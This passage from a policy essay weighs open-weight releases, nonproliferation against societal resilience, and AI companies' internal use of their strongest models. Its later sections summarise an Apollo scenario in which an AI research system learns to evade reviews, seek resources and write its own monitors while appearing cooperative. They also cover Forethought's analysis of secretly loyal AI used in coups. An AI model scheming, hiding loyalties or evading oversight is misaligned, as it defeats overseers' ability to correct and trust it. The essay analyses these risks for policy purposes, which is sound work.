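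The framework recommends the most intensive checks for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones. That would leave out open models that only match the best closed ones, but these can still add a great deal of risk because nobody controls how people use them.

NTIA's plan to wait and watch was defensible on the evidence available in 2024, but it works only if the government can act faster than open developers can catch up. A later section gives the measured lags.

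### Releasing weights in tiers

Özcan and colleagues, whose proposal dates from July 2025 and appeared in a research archive in February 2026, tried to avoid an all-or-nothing choice. In their scheme, a model's access depends on how dangerous independent tests show it to be:

- Anyone can download models that meet a credible safety standard. They expected this to include many of the models available in 2025.
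- Only verified researchers can download models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. The examples they give are medical databases such as UK Biobank, which check who applicants are and how they protect the data.
- Other researchers can experiment with a restricted model in a sandbox, an isolated system that lets them use it without receiving the weights.
- Some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, even though most of the world would then have no access to them.

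Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Developers would use them to assign each model to a tier, and a model could later move to a more open tier if safeguards improved. Researchers were working on weights that resist tampering, encryption that prevents unauthorised changes, and ways to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. All three were at an early stage, and further training might restore the unlearned knowledge.

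Under the proposal, scientists would no longer depend entirely on a developer's goodwill, which answers one of the objections to closed models. The second tier, verified access, is the weakest part. Meta tried it with LLaMA, and the weights were public within a week. One careless researcher can do only limited damage with a medical database, but a single leaked copy of a dangerous model can supply everyone who wants it. The sandbox is therefore safer, although it rules out some research that needs the weights.

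The tiers would also have to apply to developers who disagree about the danger. In 2025, OpenAI delayed an open-weight model over safety concerns, while Meta published Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Özcan and colleagues called for safety institutes in different countries to agree on common standards, because people anywhere can download an open model. Without common standards, the least cautious developer able to build a capability would decide how widely it spreads.

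## Restricting access or preparing society, 2024–2026

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that broadly matched OpenAI's closed model o1. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full version that December. The short gap showed how little time governments might have to act before open developers catch up.

### What DeepSeek-R1 changed

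To guard against imitators, OpenAI kept o1's weights private and hid the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering, which rivals could have used as training data. But DeepSeek soon found some of the core ideas behind o1 independently, as OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, acknowledged in a message quoted in the forum post *DeepSeek*.

DeepSeek then made the method easy to copy. It trained smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 examples, many with R1's reasoning written out. Some of these models came close to OpenAI's o1-mini in programming contests and beat it on a mathematics benchmark. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025) considered this the most important part of the release in *DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed*. Anyone could now use R1 to produce such examples and turn another strong model into a reasoning model,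 so hiding the chain of thought no longer gave much protection against copying.

Investors reacted to the model's low reported cost. DeepSeek had said that it cost less than $6 million, which McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, put at 3% to 5% of the reported cost of o1. On 27 January, the chip-maker Nvidia lost about 17% of its value, or roughly $600 billion, and the Nasdaq index fell by more than 3%. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the model "AI's Sputnik moment".

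The comparison was misleading. The $6 million covered only the final training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, not research or chip purchases. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold each year. V3 was also somewhat weaker than the best American models of a year earlier, which he thought accounted for another factor of two, so an eightfold drop in cost would have been normal. Amodei was writing about a competitor, but Just Security, a law and policy site, also found that DeepSeek's savings fitted the existing trend.

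Costs therefore fell steadily, with no sudden break. The steady decline is the bigger problem for anyone hoping to restrict access, because it eventually makes any given capability cheap.

Clark concluded that the spread of AI was now guaranteed, while Amodei concluded that American controls on chip exports mattered more than ever. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips, which are much harder to smuggle than the tens of thousands DeepSeek reportedly had. These views are compatible because export controls may keep a country from reaching the frontier first but do little to stop people from running an already published model.

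### Why control becomes more intrusive

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner used this distinction to argue against long-term restriction. Some policies target the frontier as it moves, and need to cover only the few developers with the largest computing clusters. Others target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. Terrorists need only a model that is good enough, and the cost of that model keeps falling.

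Toner illustrated the problem with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first, governments can watch a few mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She wrote that an AI capability that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that wanted to keep such a capability from most people would start by supervising a few companies and end up supervising people's computers, which is close to the surveillance Bostrom considered in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis".

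Toner accepted that AI might soon help people carry out catastrophic attacks, and she criticised supporters of open models who say only that restriction won't work. She proposed treating the time before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer and using it to prepare. She favoured short delays, such as keeping frontier models closed for months or years, but only to gain time.

### Adapting to a capability that has spread

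*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already set out what such preparation could include. It described five steps leading to harm: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI safety policy concerns the first two steps. Adaptation takes those as given and tries to reduce the damage at the other three.

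One of the paper's examples is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to each recipient. The target is an arms manufacturer, and the criminal wants to sell its secrets to a foreign state. Society can intervene in three places:

- **Avoidance** makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can keep its employees' names and contact details private, and governments can make punishment more likely.
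- **Defence** reduces the chance that the attack works. The company can train its staff to recognise such emails, install software that flags them, and require a second employee's approval to open the most sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after a successful theft. The company can keep false documents on its servers so that the buyer can't trust what it gets. Governments can also make it less attractive for weapons engineers to work for the foreign state, which may need their know-how to use the documents.

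None of these measures requires control over the AI model, so they work equally well against an open model, a stolen one or a human fraudster. They also preserve the model's useful capabilities, whereas deleting its knowledge of viruses could hinder medical students as well as terrorists.

Bernardi and colleagues offered the framework to help people find ideas and didn't test how well the measures work. They noted that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Each measure needs someone to pay for it and enough time to put it in place.

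### How long society is exposed

The time problem reduces to simple arithmetic. Suppose a defence takes *R* months to prepare, starting when the buffer starts, and the buffer lasts *B* months. Society is then exposed for

*E* = max(0, *R* − *B*)

months, that is, for the larger of zero and *R* − *B*.

In two invented cases, the buffer is six months. In the first, a new model can find flaws in hospital software. Engineers need two months to find and repair the flaws, and hospitals need another six to install the repairs, so *R* is 8. In the second, a model can help someone design a dangerous virus. Scientists need six months to design a vaccine, and trials and production take another 30 months, so *R* is 36.

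If the developer lets defenders use the model three months before it would otherwise have shown the capability to anyone outside, and the date of wide availability doesn't change, the buffer grows to nine months.

| | Preparation (*R*) | Exposure with a six-month buffer | Exposure with three months' early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fix | 8 months | 2 months | None |
| Vaccine programme | 36 months | 30 months | 27 months |

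Early access closes the gap for the hospitals but barely changes it for the vaccine. Even if the model also halved the vaccine's design time, 24 months of exposure would remain, because trials and factories take up most of the programme. Early access can also backfire. If news of the model spurs rivals to publish an equivalent three months sooner, the buffer shrinks back to six months.

For slow defences, early warning helps more than early access. A reliable forecast two years before the first demonstration would cut the vaccine gap from 30 months to six. Toner therefore counted the buffer from the moment experts can clearly see a capability coming. OpenAI had recently reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, so she concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

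The formula covers one capability at a time, but new ones keep arriving. If a new model exposed another set of hospital flaws every six months, hospitals would be vulnerable for two months out of every six, even if they started fixing each set immediately. If people became able to make a new type of virus every six months, the world would always be waiting for about five vaccines.

*R* also usually varies between organisations. A large hospital may install a repair in a week while a small clinic takes two years, and an attacker can choose to target the clinic. The amount of harm depends not only on the length of the exposure but also on how many people want to attack and how much damage each could do. A later section describes how quickly organisations repaired flaws in 2026.

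Restricting access lengthens *B*, and resilience shortens *R*. For a single capability, delaying its spread by three months helps as much as finishing the defence three months sooner. The dispute is about which of these approaches governments can carry out, for how long, and with what burden on everyone else.

### The case for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known recent argument for restriction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it favours attackers, they consider restriction debatable when the harm stays local, and would restrict the technology when the harm could be catastrophic.

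They put biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure in the last group. Viruses multiply while scientists look for a treatment, and many known viruses have no cure. Software in water plants and power grids can go unpatched for years or decades, because some systems can't stop running long enough for an update, some depend on old programs, and some use software whose maker has gone out of business. A browser such as Chrome is much easier to defend because it gets frequent updates. In the formula, *R* is very large for the systems whose failure would do the most damage.

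Their programme has three parts:

- **Compute security** would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each transfer, inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be, and the chips could report their location and shut down in the wrong country.
- **Information security** would protect model weights from terrorists and from employees who want to publish them. Hendrycks and colleagues thought it implausible to keep out the most capable states, and considered public release a greater danger than theft by a rival power.
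- **AI security** would make hosted models refuse dangerous requests. Companies would verify customers such as virologists before giving them fuller access, and governments would test the safeguards.

They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that equals an expert virologist. As a precedent, they point out that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on weapons of mass destruction out of self-interest.

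Hendrycks and colleagues want several major powers to have advanced AI and to keep it from terrorists and small pariah states. They oppose a single government project to build superintelligence because they expect rival states to sabotage it. Their proposal would concentrate AI less than control by one government would, but most of the world would still depend on decisions made by a few governments.

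The first part becomes harder to enforce each year because a given AI capability needs fewer chips, whereas a nuclear weapon still needs a substantial amount of enriched uranium. Toner thought export controls could limit who builds the largest clusters but could not stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. Biology may be especially hard to control this way, since specialised tools such as AlphaFold need far less computation than the leading language models. The ban on publishing certain weights doesn't depend on counting chips, but it works only if every developer able to build such a model complies.

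### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the opposite case in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, also published in April 2025. They used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They thought governments should reject nonproliferation and make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk.

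They argued that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that criminals can ignore licences. They also argued that restriction leaves fewer companies in the market, so many products come to rely on the same few models and share their flaws. They compared this to the 2000s, when computer worms could spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

The hospital example illustrates their objection that nonproliferation creates a single point of failure. Suppose a government keeps the hacking model out of circulation for two years, and hospitals do nothing because the danger seems remote. If the weights then leak, the hospitals face the full eight months of exposure. If they had used the first eight months to prepare, they would have faced no exposure. This is a good argument against relying on restriction alone, but it doesn't show that the two years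 were worthless.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that a model can tell good uses from bad ones. A model that writes a persuasive email can't detect whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. They would therefore rely on email filters, secure browsers and staff training, which overlap with the defences Bernardi and colleagues proposed. To guard against biological weapons, they would screen orders for the necessary materials.

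### How fast do institutions adopt technology?

Much of their confidence that AI's effects will be manageable comes from how slowly people have adopted new technologies. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. A study from August 2024 found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In safety-critical fields, organisations have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

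The forecasting group AI Futures Project disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that advanced AI won't be slow to spread once it exists. Past technologies are inconclusive evidence, because a factory owner had to work out how to use electricity, whereas a sufficiently advanced AI might do much of the reorganising. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten and that experiments on people take time however clever the experimenter is.

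Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that AI will be adopted slowly, slow adoption protects society only from some dangers. It gives people time to notice faulty products, adjust to lost jobs and avoid handing over too many decisions. It does nothing to slow an attacker, who doesn't need to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in a May 2026 Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, and say their case on misuse rests instead on the balance between attack and defence.

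Slow adoption can make misuse more dangerous. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI for patient care will probably also be slow to use it to find flaws in its network. That lengthens *R* but doesn't change *B*, which depends on developers.

### Extraordinary intervention

The 2026 essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI's economic effects looked normal but thought its dangers justified extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary the more it has of these features:

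- It restricts something because of harm that people expect but haven't yet seen.
- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

By this standard, testing models before release to give defenders time ranks low, while licensing each new model and banning open weights rank high. The essay accepts that testing before release could help. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would keep demanding more power as costs fell, and they ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

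Their main historical example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, sought guaranteed access to private messages and criminally investigated a programmer. Courts and later administrations reversed these policies, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example shows that governments can badly misjudge a technology, but it is weaker evidence about technologies that mostly help attackers, because encryption mostly protects people.

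Automated tools for finding software flaws are a closer parallel. They have outperformed unaided humans for years and are free to download, yet they became a standard part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites, and that AI could put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Their view of the risk to these systems is now close to that of Hendrycks and colleagues, and the two groups disagree mainly about the remedy.

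Kapoor and Narayanan argue that publicly available models trail the best closed ones by at most a few months, so restricting access can't delay the spread of capabilities for long. But a gap this short is also a problem for resilience, because it leaves society only a few months to prepare. A later section gives measurements of the gap.

They also explain why governments have invested so little in resilience. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies and local bodies, and they don't think the US federal government is good at any of these. A president can restrict a company with a single order, and blaming the company is more satisfying. The policy they prefer may not happen for these reasons. If governments stay as slow as the essay describes, *R* will be long in practice, even if it could be short in principle.

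### When no defence can be ready

Resilience is hardest to rely on when *R* is much longer than any plausible buffer, as with a new virus that spreads between people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that information about biological weapons is already online and that the defences that stop terrorists today will also stop those with AI. This is only partly convincing, because few people today have the skill to make such a weapon. If this scarcity is one of the existing defences, an AI that replaces the skill removes it. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway despite its limited expertise. Hendrycks and colleagues fear what a similar group could do with expert advice from AI.

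Some preparation doesn't have to wait for a particular virus. Toner's suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, wider disease monitoring, and drugs and vaccines that work against many viruses. Governments can start on all of these before any model is dangerous. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen their customers. Such screening is avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' framework, but it also restricts access to materials rather than models. It works as long as an attacker still needs something that is hard to get.

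Another invented example shows how these measures combine. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack in each of the 30 months before the vaccine is ready. Screening would stop three-quarters of attacks, and keeping the model's weights private would delay its spread by a year.

| | Chance of at least one attack before the vaccine is ready |
|---|---|
| No action | 26% |
| One-year delay | 17% |
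| Screening | 7% |
| Both | 4% |

Screening lowers the risk more than the delay does here only because of the figures chosen, but with any similar figures, using both lowers it more than using either alone. Even then, a 4% risk of catastrophe is very high. Toner doesn't claim adaptation would always be enough. If several such threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she wrote, "I don't particularly like our chances".

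The formula does not work when no defence is in sight. Hendrycks and colleagues mention mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms with reversed molecular structures that might evade immune defences. Leading researchers have urged scientists not to create them. *R* then has no known limit, so society stays exposed once the capability spreads. A delay only postpones this exposure, but it is still worthwhile because people are safe while it lasts and someone may find a defence.

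This makes a ban on publishing the weights of expert virologist models easier to justify than most forms of nonproliferation. The ban names one capability, so it meets Kapoor and Narayanan's demand for a stated limit and leaves other open models unrestricted. It is still precautionary, and it restricts developers because of what others might do. It would allow time to develop defences only while few developers can train such a model, and their number grows as training costs fall. If no defence exists by the time many developers can, protection would depend mostly on controlling DNA and laboratory equipment.

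## Powerful models kept inside a few companies, 2024–2026

A developer that keeps a dangerous model's weights private can still use the model itself. This seemed minor while language models were mostly products to sell. It became more important as models learned to program, because a model that speeds up AI research is valuable to its developer even if no customer uses it. By 2024, Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code.

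In April 2025 the safety organisation Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper argued that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. It warned that a company could lose control of such a system without anyone outside knowing it existed, or that a small group could use it to take power.

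### Why a developer might stop releasing

Companies release models mainly to earn money from them. Stix and colleagues thought this incentive could weaken. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest workers, and if its best model could take it from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, the company might gain far more by using the model itself than by selling access to it. A release also helps competitors, who can use the model in their own research or train on its answers. If the first company to build AGI takes most of the rewards, it has little reason to help others build it too. The start-up Safe Superintelligence has said that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which implies that it will keep everything it builds before then in-house.

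Most developers can't afford to keep their best models to themselves. They need customers and investors to pay for chips, and they lose business if they withhold a model while rivals sell similar ones. The leading companies were still releasing models that set new records in 2026, so the complete withdrawal that Stix and colleagues feared hasn't happened. Partial withdrawal is more plausible. A company might release a model months late, or release a weaker one and keep the best for itself.

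The version that staff use may also be less safe than the one customers get. Companies commonly experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal model might also have permission to change the company's code, start experiments on its chips or help train the next model, none of which a chatbot on a public website can do. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had almost no public evidence about how companies configure their internal models, so this part of their study is mostly reasoning about incentives. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) later reported that companies had often failed to put internal safeguards in place, according to Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who had written a paper with senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

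### How an internal lead could compound

Apollo worried most about a loop in which a company uses its best model to help design the next one. The new model is better at research, so the company replaces the old one with it, and the model after that arrives sooner. With each round, people check less of the work because there is more of it and it comes faster.

To illustrate the possible speed, Stix and colleagues started from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, meaning that a developer needs a third as much computation to reach the same performance a year later. If AI researchers raised this to ninefold, the company would make a year of ordinary progress in six months, since two threefold improvements make a ninefold one. That doubles the speed of progress, though they described it as tripling the rate. Tripling the speed would improve algorithms 27-fold in a year, and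 a year of ordinary progress would take four months.

Even the slower figure has a large effect on which company is ahead, and the effect depends on whether companies release their models. Suppose two companies start level, and one builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. If it releases the model after six months, its rival can use it too and speeds up by the same amount, but if it never does, the rival continues at the old pace.

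| Time since the leader began using the model | Lead if it releases the model after six months | Lead if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1 year |
| 2 years | 6 months | 2 years |
| 3 years | 6 months | 3 years |

The leads are measured in months or years of progress at the old pace. In the model by Pilz and colleagues described earlier, the gap between two developers with fixed budgets stays constant because both benefit equally from better algorithms. Here the rival benefits less, so the gap keeps growing. The table overstates the benefit of release, since the leader will probably have a better model by the time the rival gets the first one. It also assumes that research speed depends only on the model. Experiments still need chips, and if chips are the bottleneck, a company with brilliant AI researchers may spend much of its time waiting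 for results.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing any of this. They follow AI progress by testing released models and watching companies build data centres. An acceleration from better software would need no new data centres, and outsiders couldn't test the unreleased models. Their first sign might be an accident or the release of a model far stronger than they expected.

Stix and colleagues described one way an accident could develop. A company gives an AI system the broad task of improving AI research. The system succeeds, so the company gives it more computing power and fewer checks. Reviews and changes of instructions slow the system down, so whenever it gets around one unnoticed, its results improve and training rewards it. Over time it learns to seek resources and avoid supervision while appearing cooperative, which researchers call scheming. By then it may be writing the software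 that is supposed to monitor it. When Apollo published this scenario, researchers had seen only clumsy forms of scheming, and only in controlled experiments. The scenario is a reason to look closely at internal systems, but it isn't evidence that one has already gone wrong.

Keeping a capability hidden also leaves society less time to prepare. A hospital can't start fixing its software in response to a model it doesn't know about. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) called this problem adaptation lag. The paper followed a workshop of 20 experts, and its contributors included researchers at both Chinese and Western institutions. At the time, the American and British government institutes tested models only before external release and had no way to track what companies used internally. The paper proposed that developers quickly tell their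 home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk arising from AI-accelerated research, and have security strong enough to stop anyone, including their own AI systems, from stealing their software. It estimated that most of the necessary safety practices would take more than two years to prepare.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, concerns what could happen if a developer controls its AI system very well, whereas the danger discussed so far comes from a system that its developer can't control.

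Their argument begins with the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out policies and workers have to turn up, and any of them can refuse. Davidson and his co-authors imagined AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. They noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years. A leader who had it would need far fewer willing people. They identified three ways this could happen:

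- Institutions could openly build AI systems that obey one person. In a military crisis, for example, a president might insist that combat robots follow the commander-in-chief, and nobody might settle what the robots should do if an order is illegal.
- Someone could build in a secret loyalty. The AI would serve its institution normally until its hidden master gave the word.
- A few people could have capabilities that nobody else can match, and use them to outmanoeuvre or hack everyone who might stop them.

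Each of these makes the others easier. Suppose the chief executive of a leading company replaces its engineers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction. The executive tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, which may not be a crime. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually the army buys drones that run on one of them. The army's testers find nothing, because the company is years ahead of them in understanding its own systems. The executive doesn't need to control the whole army, because in past coups a few battalions were sometimes enough when they could keep the rest from intervening.

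Release policy matters most for the third route. If many actors have similar capabilities, they can keep one another in check. But the capabilities that would help most with a coup, such as advanced hacking, are also the ones developers have the best safety reasons to withhold. Access could also narrow within a company. In 2025 many employees could use the strongest models, partly because their work required it. Once AI does most of the research, a company could cite security as a reason to restrict its models to a handful of executives.

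Davidson and his co-authors wanted safeguards in place before AI could meaningfully assist a coup. Developers would train models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties or get around security. Outside auditors with access to the weights and training data would look for secret loyalties. Different teams would control different stages of development, and the company would record a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that later tampering would show. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and divide command of it so that no single person could direct enough systems to seize power.

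The people with the best opportunity for a coup would also be in charge of many of the safeguards, which is an obvious weakness. The paper answers that some safeguards, such as terms in a contract between a company and a government, need two parties to change them, and that many people who would take an easy opportunity wouldn't work for years to create one. Both points seem right, but the safeguards would still offer little protection against someone determined.

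The full scenario is a long chain of events that require technology nobody had in 2025. Developers could already train a model to deceive its users, but only in basic ways that were easy to discover. A coup leader would also have to trust the AI, and an AI that only pretended to be loyal could take power for itself. The argument about exclusive access is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on robot soldiers or hidden loyalties. If a head of state had much better advice on strategy, propaganda and legal loopholes than any opponent, they could weaken a democracy by familiar methods.

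Where a capability is too dangerous for the public, the paper recommended sharing it with many people inside the company, its auditors, and both the executive and the legislature. Criminals can then be denied access to the model without one person controlling it.

### One Western project or several?

If a few companies will hold the strongest models anyway, governments could merge their efforts into a single supervised project. A US congressional commission had called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argued against the idea, though with a great deal of uncertainty.

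A merger would end the race between Western companies, but it would also remove some benefits of competition. Rivals have reasons to find flaws in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Regulation might slow the race without a merger.

Pooling the companies' chips might lengthen the American lead over China, and in the race model described earlier a longer lead leaves more room for caution. But China might respond by pooling its own chips or trying to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A large government project might also be slow and bureaucratic. And if politicians had justified the merger as the way to beat China, they would find it hard to order a pause at the crucial moment, even if the lead were long enough to allow one.

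It is just as hard to tell whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to protect and could get help from the government's best specialists, but it would be a much more attractive target. Forethought considered a merger more likely to keep out ordinary thieves than to keep out China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have more reason to mount one.

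The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have no competitor that could recognise and expose its misconduct, and no commercial need to offer its best models to anyone. It would also work closely with the president. A government could write rules against abuse and let private firms sell access to the project's models, but Forethought replied that a monopoly would share its technology only while that policy lasted, whereas competing companies have to share theirs to survive. This was its main reason for thinking centralisation would probably be harmful.

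People who favour a single project give more weight to the chance that someone builds an AI nobody can control. If five independent projects each had a 5% chance of building one, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23%. Merging them would lower that to 5%, unless the merged project took greater risks than the companies had. Merging would reduce the risk less if the companies use similar methods, because their systems would then tend to be safe or unsafe together. Supporters also expect a merger to slow progress considerably, which they see as an advantage.

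Forethought listed this trade-off among the ways its analysis could be wrong. It said it put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, a lower estimate than many others in the field give. Someone who put that chance at 50% could accept the rest of the analysis and still favor a single project. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether uncontrolled AI or a small group of people is the greater threat, and less about what a merger would do.

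Some proposals try to avoid choosing between a central project and separate companies. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then pass its models to private companies that adapt them and compete to sell them. Or governments could leave the companies separate but limit how far the leader gets ahead. Forethought suggested requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation. That would help prevent the leader from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, but it would also bring more developers close to the frontier. More recently, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note that Forethought described as work in progress, tentatively favoured a project run by several countries.

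### How far ahead are the internal models?

Only a few cases of companies keeping powerful models internal are well documented. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023. It finished Voice Engine, a program that imitates a person's voice, in late 2022 and didn't make it public until early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues, who collected these examples, praised OpenAI's caution over Voice Engine because the company used the time for safety research. At the pace of progress at the time, a company couldn't have got very far ahead unseen in six months.

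A newer estimate, from Brinton's November forum essay *If it's not safe for the public*, covers Anthropic from late February to late September 2026. It uses a chart by METR, a research group that tests AI models, which plots Anthropic's internal and public models on an index of general capability. Brinton calculates that the best internal model was about 5 points ahead of the best public one on an average day. If those points are comparable to the points on Epoch AI's index, on which the public frontier has been rising by 14 a year, the gap equalled about four months of progress.

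This estimate is one person's reading of a chart, and it covers a period when Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos from most users. It may also understate how early the capabilities existed, because the chart dates each internal model from when most of Anthropic's employees could use it, and a smaller team would have had it before then. Still, the estimate suggests a gap of months rather than years. Whether a gap of that length is harmless depends on how much research a company can do in that time.

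OpenAI has published some evidence on that question. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which appeared in September, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November it followed this with estimates of how often its agents complete tasks without human help, which appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

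| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled in seven months for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

These percentages don't translate directly into faster progress. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and the other 54% took as long as before, research would go about 1.85 times as fast, slightly below the doubling in Apollo's calculation. The real effect could be larger, because agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone. But it is more likely to be smaller, because researchers presumably hand over the tasks agents are good at, someone has to check the results, and large experiments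 still take time to run. OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than its figures for coding and experiments might suggest, and said that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

The loop that Stix and colleagues described has therefore begun, with people still involved. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. Few universities could afford that, so even a publicly available agent may speed up research mostly at the companies that are already ahead.

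### What developers have to disclose

OpenAI published its figures voluntarily, arguing that people can't govern AI democratically unless they know how it is developing inside the companies. It chose what to measure, and most laws wouldn't prevent it from ending publication at any time. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that developers' legal duties begin mainly when they release a system to outsiders. Public use also puts pressure on developers that internal use doesn't, because customers notice problems and complain about them.

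Whether a law covers models used only inside a company could depend partly on how it words "deploy". Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most of them the word could cover more than public or commercial release. A few explicitly included a company's own use. They also pointed out that companies working with dangerous pathogens, new chemicals or new pesticides already face oversight before they have anything to sell.

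California's SB 53 goes further than most laws in covering companies' internal use of their own models. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send the state summaries of these internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set themselves.

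However, the law leaves much of what happens before a model's release hidden from the public. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so other companies, researchers and voters may never see them. A developer has to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others. It doesn't have to disclose how much AI is speeding up its research, although that would be the best early sign of a compounding lead. The law's list of catastrophic risks also doesn't include a few people quietly accumulating power.

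In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). These disclosures could show how much AI is speeding up the companies' research, which SB 53 doesn't require them to disclose. If every leading developer regularly reported figures like OpenAI's, using a common definition, a government could see whether one of them was pulling ahead of the rest.

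### When holding a model back makes sense

Brinton proposed the simpler remedy of having companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research. Everyone could then see what was driving progress, and no company could get ahead by using a model that others lacked. But a model can be too dangerous to release and still be reasonably safe for its developer's staff to use. If a model can break into hospital computer systems, criminals could use it for attacks, while a few hundred employees whose activity the company records could use it to find and fix the flaws. Brinton's rule would force the company to either release such a model too early or stop using it for research, and competition would push it towards release.

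The case for holding a model back is strongest when the model can improve AI systems by itself. Clymer and colleagues pointed out that such a model, if stolen, would keep getting more dangerous. Each additional developer that has one also makes it harder for all of them to agree on precautions. If the leading developer keeps its model to itself, it can use the time to strengthen its security, study the model, or put its automated researchers to work on safety. OpenAI gives safety work as a reason for automating AI research at all, since an automated AI researcher could also do safety research.

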